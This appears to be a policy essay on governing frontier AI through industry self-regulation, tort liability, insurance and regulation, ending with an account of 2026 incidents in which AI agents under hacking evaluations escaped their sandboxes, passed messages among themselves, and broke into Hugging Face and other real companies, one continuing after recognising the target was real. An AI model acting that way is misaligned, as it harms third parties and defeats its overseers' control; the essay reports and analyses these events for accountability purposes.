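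The evidence that INPO caused the improvement in nuclear safety is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period. There are also no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about concentrated industries, where almost every company adopts a programme at the same time. INPO also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years.

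Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster offers a rough comparison. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that formal compliance there coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Evidently, fear of a technology and oversight by a regulator are not enough to make operators look for their own faults.

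INPO took power away from the managers of individual plants, who could no longer hide poor practice from the rest of the industry. Their peers could now learn of it and demand an explanation, while the NRC kept the power to stop a reactor. People living near a plant may be safer because of INPO, but they can't read its grades, and on Philip Pettit's view they still depend on the goodwill of people they don't control. INPO may need this secrecy, since operators would probably be less frank with inspectors who published everything.

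### How far four cases can be trusted

The companies that join a voluntary programme are rarely typical. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes several resulting problems. Bad performers may join to benefit from the other members' reputation (adverse selection), and members may do less once they have joined (moral hazard). Other companies may stay out and still benefit from the industry's improved reputation. Responsible Care showed clear signs of adverse selection. In AI, better performers may be more likely to join early, since the earliest signatories of the 2023 White House commitments later scored better than the rest. Neither pattern is strong evidence of how joining affected companies' behaviour.

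Industries also select themselves into codes. Nash reviewed environmental codes in American trade associations and found that they emerged where the public and the government saw an industry as unsafe or untrustworthy. Comparing industries with and without codes would therefore tend to make codes look worse than they are. But fear of regulation may lead an industry both to adopt a code and to improve, which would make the code look better than it is.

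Researchers also bias the evidence by studying what they can measure. King and Lenox admit that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because nobody is obliged to report the data. Programmes in those industries don't appear in the literature, whether they worked or collapsed. INPO and Responsible Care became famous partly because they contrast so neatly. The wider evidence is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial debate in which some economists find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others find them useless or harmful.

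Examining how inspection, competition and punishment worked in four well-known cases helps show what a successful voluntary programme depended on, but four such cases can't establish how often these programmes succeed.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

According to King, effective programmes have outside pressure on members, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum for changing the rules. Rees's account of INPO adds a small membership, weak competition, and members who all suffer when one fails. The car and garment factory examples suggest a seventh condition, a result that outsiders can measure. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

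**A small membership that includes everyone who matters.** Frontier AI meets this condition halfway at best. Few companies can train frontier models, so the membership can be small, but the White House accord leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. A model built by a company outside the accord can hurt people anywhere. INPO included every American nuclear operator, and a reactor abroad could not take a Pennsylvania utility's customers.

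**Weak competition.** Frontier AI does not meet this condition at all, because developers compete for the same customers, investors and staff. American utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators approved, so an operator could shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival, and could lend its best engineers to another company without giving away an advantage.

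A serious accident at one AI developer would probably bring regulation or public anger down on all of them. The breaches of 2026 already had some of this effect, since the accord covers companies whether or not their own models had hacked into anyone's systems. But the shared threat is weaker than it was for nuclear power, because hospitals and banks that rely on AI would find it hard to give up, and a developer with a reputation for care might win business after a rival's accident. A catastrophe would hurt every developer, but by then it would be too late for them to organise to prevent it.

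**Impartial and informed inspectors.** AI is improving on this condition from a low starting point. Kierans and colleagues describe developers' safety practices, testing procedures and governance as highly opaque, which leaves most of the checking to the companies or to evaluators they hire. The recent promises to give evaluators deeper access and bring in outside auditors should help, but given Responsible Care's experience, it seems wise to wait to see what the auditors examine before counting this condition as met. INPO's inspectors judged how people ran the reactor and could compare it with every other reactor in the country, while an auditor who sees only one developer's paperwork can do neither. Rival developers could supply the missing expertise by inspecting one another, but they would then learn each other's secrets, and the arrangement might breach competition law.

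**Results that outsiders can measure.** Inspectors in Bangladesh could return to a factory and see whether it had installed a fire door. Regulators could measure a car's emissions, even if the test understated them. AI safety frameworks rarely state their thresholds as numbers, and nobody has a good measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders could still count security incidents, the days between finding a flaw and fixing it, or the share of dangerous requests that get past a safeguard. A voluntary programme could enforce limits on these measures, though they reveal little about the rare, very large harms that worry people most. Meltdowns are also rare, but nuclear operators could track emergency shutdowns and equipment failures as warning signs. Kierans and colleagues treat nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, but concede that the sources and likelihood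 of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

**A way to change the rules.** Frontier AI meets this condition almost too easily, since each developer can weaken its own framework. The garment brands and unions had to negotiate with each other to change the Accord.

**Some programmes were backed by an outside body that could punish companies.** INPO could report a bad plant to an agency with the power to close it. The Accord had arbitrators, and the European Commission eventually carried out its threat to legislate against carmakers. The White House accord has no such body behind it, and no US federal body licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. California's fines are a stronger penalty than Responsible Care ever had, but at no more than $1 million per violation, they are small compared with the €235 million that a carmaker could owe for missing its target by 5 grams.

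A government could supply this last condition by law and help with inspection and measurement. It would have much more trouble recreating the quiet market in which nuclear operators learned to correct one another. INPO's record therefore supports putting a regulator behind AI companies' promises more than it supports expecting those promises to work as well as INPO did.

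## How liability changes a developer's incentives

The prospect of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to prevent injuries, even if it never promised to. The strength of that reason depends on what the injured person has to prove and how much the developer can pay.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Most American accident cases turn on negligence. The best-known statement of the test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution when

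B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. Economists usually read P as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a developer is about to test a model's hacking skills. For $3 million, it could cut the test computers off from the internet, which would lower the chance of the model breaking into another company's systems from 5% to 1%. A break-in would do $200 million of damage. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $8 million (4% of $200 million), which is more than it costs, so skipping it would be negligent. If the precaution cost $10 million, skipping it would be reasonable and the victim of a break-in would get nothing.

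Shavell (2008) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that strict liability and negligence can both lead a potential injurer to take the level of care that is best for society. Let *x* be a developer's spending on care, *p(x)* the resulting chance of an accident, and *h* the harm. The best level of care minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*. Under strict liability the developer pays that whole sum, so it chooses the level that minimizes it. Under negligence, if courts require exactly that level of care, the developer provides it because it then owes nothing for accidents.

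In this simple model, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care. In practice, a court applying negligence has to work out what each precaution would have cost and how much it would have helped, while under strict liability it needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. A developer unsure how much care a court will require under negligence may also spend too much on precautions to avoid being found liable.

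Courts rarely do this arithmetic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that they mostly compare the defendant's conduct with the best practice in its industry. But Hand ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that following industry practice does not always protect a defendant from liability. Two tugs without working radios lost two coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. With radios, the crews would have heard the forecast in time to take shelter, but most tug owners did not supply them. The court held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap, available device.

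A court could therefore find a frontier developer negligent for skipping a test that all its rivals also skip. Industry practice is still strong evidence of what is reasonable, and a jury would need an expert to explain what the whole industry had missed. Radios already existed in 1928, but a plaintiff can't easily blame a developer for lacking a safeguard that nobody has invented. This is one reason the law professor Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that negligence law requires only well-established safety practices, while a developer that pays for every accident has a reason to look for new ones.

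### What strict liability adds, and what it may cost

Negligence also lets a developer that takes reasonable care ignore the risk that remains. Suppose a release would be worth $60 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Even with every reasonable precaution, it has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $100 million, which exceeds the benefit. The developer would still go ahead under negligence, because it would owe nothing if the accident happened, but it would hold back under strict liability, because it would expect to pay $100 million. Shavell describes this as a problem with the level of an activity rather than the care taken over it, and for AI the activity includes building the next model at all.

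Product liability lies between the two rules. American courts hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a product that departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a hidden crack. A plaintiff who challenges the design itself usually has to show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed, which is close to proving negligence. Whether an AI model counts as a product is still disputed in the United States. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that an EU directive taking effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

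Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that product liability fits frontier models badly in several situations, including when a developer uses a model only internally and when a thief might take a model's weights. In both cases the developer has sold nothing. Product liability also focuses on the interests of consumers, who need the law's help less than strangers do. As Shavell points out, customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, but strangers have no such influence.

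Ramakrishnan's article is the most detailed recent defence of negligence for frontier AI. In one example, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft. In another, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would or should make the original developer pay.

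The reasoning behind these examples is that a general-purpose technology greatly benefits people who never pay its developer. A developer that is liable for all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit will be too cautious. For example, a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine helps many people, but a few may use the answers to hurt themselves. A developer liable for every such injury would probably make its model refuse these questions far too often.

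Weil answers that the government should subsidise the benefits directly and still make developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change the decision about the medicine question, because the developer receives the money whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help. Ramakrishnan thinks that legislatures are unlikely to enact one, and that running it would take a great deal of expertise. This objection seems right for everyday uses, but it is weaker against a strict rule confined to very large harms, because few people lose anything when a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus.

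Medical implants provide some evidence that liability can hold back useful products. Around 1990, jaw implants coated with DuPont's Teflon were failing and their manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only the material. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent heavily on lawyers, and it and other large suppliers withdrew from the market for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for implants fell by about 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting of materials like Teflon did not change significantly.

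A frontier developer resembles DuPont in that thousands of smaller companies build products on its models, so a rule aimed at the developer could also hurt those companies. But DuPont lost little by leaving the implant market, because implants were a tiny part of its sales. A frontier developer would be much more reluctant to abandon the businesses that build on its models, because they are among its main customers. Liability also doesn't always reduce innovation. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that new medical-device patents fell after American states limited doctors' and hospitals' liability, presumably because safer devices had become less valuable to doctors and hospitals.

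### Is advanced AI ultrahazardous?

American courts apply strict liability to a few activities that they call ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example, because debris can land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in the same category. Juries would no longer have to work through cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care, and the prospect of large damages would give developers a reason to build better safeguards.

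Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity is subject to strict liability if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

Porcaro has a good case that some risk remains despite reasonable care, since developers themselves say that their safeguards are imperfect. The main example, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, supports this less well. By Porcaro's own account, OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took almost a week to realise that it was responsible. Ordinary precautions might have prevented the accident, so it is a case for negligence and provides little evidence of the risk that would have remained if OpenAI had been careful.

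The requirement of physical harm is a greater obstacle, as Porcaro acknowledges. The doctrine developed from cases of injury and property damage, while most harm from AI so far has involved stolen data, lost money or psychological distress. Courts might stretch the doctrine to cover a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's equipment. But the disasters that most worry people about frontier AI, such as an engineered disease or a wrecked power grid, would plainly meet the requirement.

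A plaintiff's success on the question of common use may depend on how the court describes the activity. Talking to a chatbot is about as common as driving, but only a handful of companies test models trained to break into computers. A court persuaded to look at the narrower activity could apply strict liability to it without making every AI software maker pay for every accident.

Even so, Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. A legislature could decide this by statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a bill that would apply strict liability only to frontier developers, and only for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Such a limit avoids most of Ramakrishnan's objections, including those about coding lessons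 and medicine doses.

Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise that wouldn't need the ultrahazardous label. If a model did something that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or plainly failed to work as people may legitimately expect, the victim's case would go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Anat Lior, another law professor interviewed by Axios, similarly says that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the incident without examining the car's data.

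### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability gives a developer less reason to take precautions if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Consider a precaution that costs $400 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm from 2% to 1%. It reduces expected harm by $1 billion, so the developer ought to take it. But if the developer could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution would save it just 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer declines. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof, and even a very rich company can be in that position.

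Under strict liability, the developer would need more than $40 billion at stake before the precaution was worth its cost. A larger potential harm wouldn't strengthen the incentive because, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains, once damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

A negligence rule does slightly better in this example, even though it is more lenient. A developer that takes the precaution spends $400 million and owes nothing if the accident still happens. One that doesn't take it faces a 2% chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $400 million. So a developer worth a little more than $20 billion would take the precaution. This works only if the developer knows a court would recognise that the precaution was necessary.

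Trout examined which AI companies might be judgment-proof against a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid. Smaller developers plausibly could not, partly because much of their value lay in staff and know-how, which creditors can't easily seize. Trout noted that some of the startups' revenues, including Anthropic's, were growing fast, so these figures are probably out of date. None of these companies had enough net assets to cover a harm of $1 trillion.

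The best evidence that this problem changes what companies do comes from Texas oil and gas. When a well runs dry, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't pollute groundwater, but a small operator can go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. Texas had let many operators avoid posting a bond, a guarantee that the state can claim if an operator doesn't clean up. In 2001 it began requiring bonds from all operators, ranging from $25,000 to $250,000 depending on the number of wells. Most operators bought the bond from an insurer, which had a reason to ask about their finances and environmental record.

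The economist Judson Boomhower studied the change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Small operators with poor environmental records left the industry, and most of their production passed to larger companies with better ones. The number of abandoned wells fell by about 70% and violations of water-protection rules by about 25%, which are large effects for such small bonds. But insurers knew what plugging a well cost and how often operators failed to do it, and nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes.

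### Making developers pay for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a big enough catastrophe, because the developer will be bankrupt or the courts may no longer be working. Weil therefore proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in cases where a smaller harm is evidence of that risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces others into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the patients as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

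In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect damages, here $2 billion. C_P is the plaintiff's harm, and C_T is the total expected harm for which people could collect damages. The E terms measure how much preventing a type of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries. A developer therefore gains little by preventing only accidents unrelated to catastrophe.

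In the drug-trial example, the developer pays in full only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If that accident had a 10% chance, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The formula can correct this because C_T is the *expected* harm, which would then be only $1 million. Each patient would receive $200 million, and the total would be $20 billion, which is everything the company in the earlier example had. The less likely the smaller accident is, the larger the awards have to be, until the developer can't pay those either.

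American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the patients' actual losses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy the constitutional right to due process. Weil can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld punitive damages of $10 million against actual losses of $19,000, partly because of the harm that the defendant's scheme might have done. Legislation could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

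*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds practical objections. Injuries that reliably signal a coming catastrophe may be hard to identify, and juries' estimates of the risk would vary widely. A developer facing unpredictable awards might find good lawyers a better investment than safety research. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and must do so before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can at least examine how a system failed. This is a fair point against regulators who claim precision, but a regulator can require a safeguard after concluding only that the risk is serious, without quantifying it as a jury must.

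Weil accepts that the plan fails if catastrophes come without warning. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that developers might work hard to eliminate the warnings while doing little about the catastrophe. That is why the formula gives so much weight to the E terms, which nobody yet knows how to estimate. The proposal is the most serious attempt to apply liability to catastrophic risk, but developers couldn't act on it without years of legal change and better measurements of AI risk.

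### The case for and against compulsory insurance

A government could also require developers to insure themselves before they release a model. Weil would require more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover its model, or investors to put up enough money instead, couldn't deploy it. An insured developer would pay for the risk immediately, through its premium, even if its executives thought an accident was impossible.

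*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that insurers would make better inspectors than auditors chosen by the developers, because insurers would be risking their own capital. Nuclear power offers some support. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and charges more for those that do badly. Trout reports that the best-known examples of insurers improving safety nearly all involve mutuals, which the insured companies own together.

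Insurance can also make people less careful, since somebody else pays for the accident. The insurer has to watch its customers closely enough to outweigh this. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks much depends on the details of the law and compares two versions:

- A poor law would require many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, and the largest developers would "insure" with their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to question them.
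- A better law would apply to a few frontier developers and to catastrophes alone. It would forbid insuring through a subsidiary and encourage the developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

Even the better version would be expensive. Insurers dislike new risks with no record of losses, and Trout expects them to charge more than 10% of the maximum payout each year or refuse to provide cover. For $20 billion of cover, that is over $2 billion a year. At the usual rates for cyber insurance, the same cover would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

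Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries about insurance are exaggerated, because many existing policies already cover harm from AI without mentioning it, and cyber insurance grew from similarly small beginnings into a $16.6 billion American business. They are probably right about ordinary accidents. However, Trout notes that standard policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the growth of insurance so far is little evidence that it would cover catastrophes.

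Insurance also doesn't fully solve the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a startup worth $2 billion buys $20 billion of cover. The $400 million precaution would lower the insurer's expected payments by $200 million, so the insurer could offer a discount of about that much. That is more than the $20 million the precaution would save the startup without insurance, but it is still less than the precaution costs, so the startup would decline. Insurance can give a small developer the same incentives as one worth $20 billion, but in this example a developer would need to be worth $40 billion to justify the precaution. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest covering more of the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

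#### The nuclear compromise

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Private companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and capped their total liability at $560 million per accident, of which the government promised to pay up to $500 million.

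The industry now provides the money itself. Each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing and Congress decides what to do. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to only about $71 million, so the cap has never mattered in an actual case. But compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost several times $16 billion.

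The liability cap amounts to a subsidy, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at only about $600,000 per reactor per year, but any such estimate depends on how likely a very large accident is assumed to be. The shared payments are more useful because they give every operator a financial interest in the other operators' safety, as INPO's members also had.

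*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a version of this bargain for AI, in which developers alone bear strict but limited liability and must carry insurance. Weil rejects the comparison, arguing that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so a regulator can require it and capping liability does little to reduce safety. Because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI model safe, developers need the strongest possible reason to find out. A $20 billion cap would make no difference to a developer that could pay only $20 billion anyway, but it would remove most of the reason for a company like Alphabet to prevent a disaster costing $100 billion.

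Trout has also proposed that the government insure the risks that no private company will. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, set by a survey of independent experts and developers. This would improve on the fees that the government once charged nuclear operators, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so did not reward careful operation.

Compulsory private insurance would give a great deal of power to a few insurers. If a developer can't release a model without cover, insurers can stop the release by refusing to provide it. An insurer with billions at stake has good reason to examine the test results. But it would answer to its owners, and if developers owned it, they could use it to make cover hard for a new rival to get. It would also have no reason to guard against harm for which courts don't award damages, such as harm to an election.

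### When to use liability, regulation or both

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two systems on four points: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether a company can pay for the harm it causes, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, these points do not all favour the same system.

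Liability lets developers choose their own precautions, which is an advantage because they know their models better than any official does. The government may know more about some of the dangers, such as which terrorist groups are looking for help with a biological weapon. Liability also suits ordinary accidents, because developers can pay for the damage, but regulation suits catastrophes better, because the damage could exceed what developers can pay.

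Developers can escape liability in several ways. The victim of a fraudulent email may never learn which model wrote it. The companies that built, adapted and hosted the model may share the blame. Other harms are too small to be worth a lawsuit. Axios describes an Australian whose AI agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system to get a place in a full class, taking it from someone else. That person is unlikely to sue. If victims sue successfully in only a quarter of cases, damages would have to be four times the harm to give the developer the right incentive.

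One cost advantage of liability is that it operates only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to be paid every year. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the parties and the courts spend another dollar or more. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off, because it would duplicate insurance they already have and the extra cost could exceed the benefit of greater safety. Regulating frontier developers would probably be cheap by comparison, because there are so few of them.

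Using both liability and regulation often works better than using either alone. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that a regulator can't tell safer companies from riskier ones, so it must set one standard for all of them. In an invented example of that model, two developers could cause accidents costing $1.6 billion and $6.4 billion, and a developer that spends *x* million dollars on care has a 1/*x* chance of an accident. The total cost is the two developers' spending on care plus the expected harm.

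| | Safer developer spends | Riskier developer spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal** | $40 million | $80 million | $240 million |
| **Regulation alone** | $63 million | $63 million | $253 million |
| **Liability alone, 64% chance of a successful suit** | $32 million | $64 million | $246 million |
| **Both, 64% chance** | $40 million | $64 million | $244 million |
| **Liability alone, 25% chance** | $20 million | $40 million | $300 million |
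| **Both, 25% chance** | $63 million | $63 million | $253 million |

When suits are fairly likely to succeed, the best standard is a modest $40 million. That standard makes the safer developer do enough, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the riskier one well beyond it. When suits seldom succeed, the threat is too weak to push either developer beyond the standard, so the standard has to be as strict as it would be without liability. A developer's inability to pay damages has a similar effect.

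For frontier AI, this suggests light regulation of harms that victims can trace to a developer who can pay for them, such as those from a chatbot's bad medical advice, and much stricter regulation of catastrophic risks. Liability and insurance are still worth having for catastrophes, but they can't replace rules that require safeguards.

Regulation can also correct a perverse effect of liability. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, a future plaintiff can use the result as evidence, whereas a developer that never tested can say it didn't know. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but still concludes that a system is "urgently required" in which public officials or neutral experts make sure developers investigate these risks. If the law requires every developer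 to run the test and report the result, none can gain by staying ignorant, and injured people have evidence to take to court.

Liability can push developers to do more than outdated rules require, as *The T.J. Hooper* did for an industry whose practices had fallen behind the technology. It loses that effect if the law treats compliance with the rules as a complete defence. A developer that had passed last year's required tests would then owe nothing for harm from a danger it discovered this year and ignored.

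## Lawsuits, investigations and attempts to limit liability

Liability deters a developer only if somebody is likely to sue. The lawsuits that followed after AI models broke into other companies' computers in 2026 show that the people with power under liability law include those who were injured, the lawyers who decide whether to take a case, judges, sometimes juries, and the insurers who pay. State attorneys general, the chief lawyers of the American states, can also sue on the public's behalf. All of them need to learn what happened, but the developer holds most of the records.

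### Who knew about the break-ins, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing how well their models could hack, without the safeguards that protect the released versions. OpenAI's models should have had no general internet access. They found a way out, went looking for answers to the test and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That article, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) together give this order of events:

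- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- **9–13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.
- **19–21 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack on the 20th and said so publicly on the 21st.

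California, which has since sued, disputes part of this. It alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report says instead that its own monitoring led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. This matters because a company that detects its own accident looks more careful than one that hears about it from the victim.

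Anthropic started looking for similar accidents on 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three such accidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database at a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

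Anthropic notified the companies on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach at first had noticed the break-in. Its first search missed a fourth case, which it disclosed on 9 September after widening the search to 481 million transcripts, Infosecurity Magazine reports. These companies could seek compensation only because Anthropic chose to look for break-ins and told them what it found.

### A nonprofit sues over the Hugging Face breach

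Hugging Face knew what had happened and was the obvious plaintiff. It asked OpenAI for $100 million and the agents' records, but The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that nothing forced OpenAI to respond, because Hugging Face had not sued. A company whose business depends on the AI industry may be reluctant to sue one of the industry's largest developers.

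On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco instead. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out its complaint, which rests on a chain of California laws:

1. The state's computer-crime law forbids anyone to knowingly access a computer without permission, or cause someone else to. LASST alleges that OpenAI did this through its agents.
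2. Only the owner or lessee of the computer can claim damages under that law. LASST therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets other people challenge an unlawful business practice.
3. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach instead of doing other work.
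4. OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. A California law in force since January 2026 rules out that defence.

LASST has some support for the third step. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that staff time an organisation diverts to fighting an unfair practice can count as a loss, provided it isn't time spent on the lawsuit. The fourth step helps LASST less than it seems to, because the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets a defendant dispute whether it caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was partly at fault.

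"Knowingly" is probably the hardest part to prove. Ruling out the autonomy defence doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The alert of 27 June partly supports this allegation, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the problem in early July didn't know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered.

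LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. The computer-crime law already forbids this, but breaking an injunction is contempt of court, which a judge can punish quickly. LASST isn't asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't offer private plaintiffs anyway. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The outcome also matters to Anthropic, which has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

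### What a lawsuit can force a developer to reveal

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. If LASST's case reaches discovery, its lawyers could ask for the messages staff exchanged on 27 June and any emails in which managers discussed restarting the tests in July. If OpenAI destroyed such records, the court could fine it or assume they were damaging.

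Outsiders can get information without suing, but usually on the developer's terms, whereas a plaintiff in discovery doesn't need the defendant's consent. Anthropic, for example, has given the evaluator METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of its break-ins. Anthropic says the agreement runs for eight weeks and can continue only if both sides agree.

The threat of discovery can also matter before anyone sues. Iowa and 15 other states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve documents about its unreleased models, safety policies and tests. Forkast reports that the letter warned of sanctions if OpenAI did not comply.

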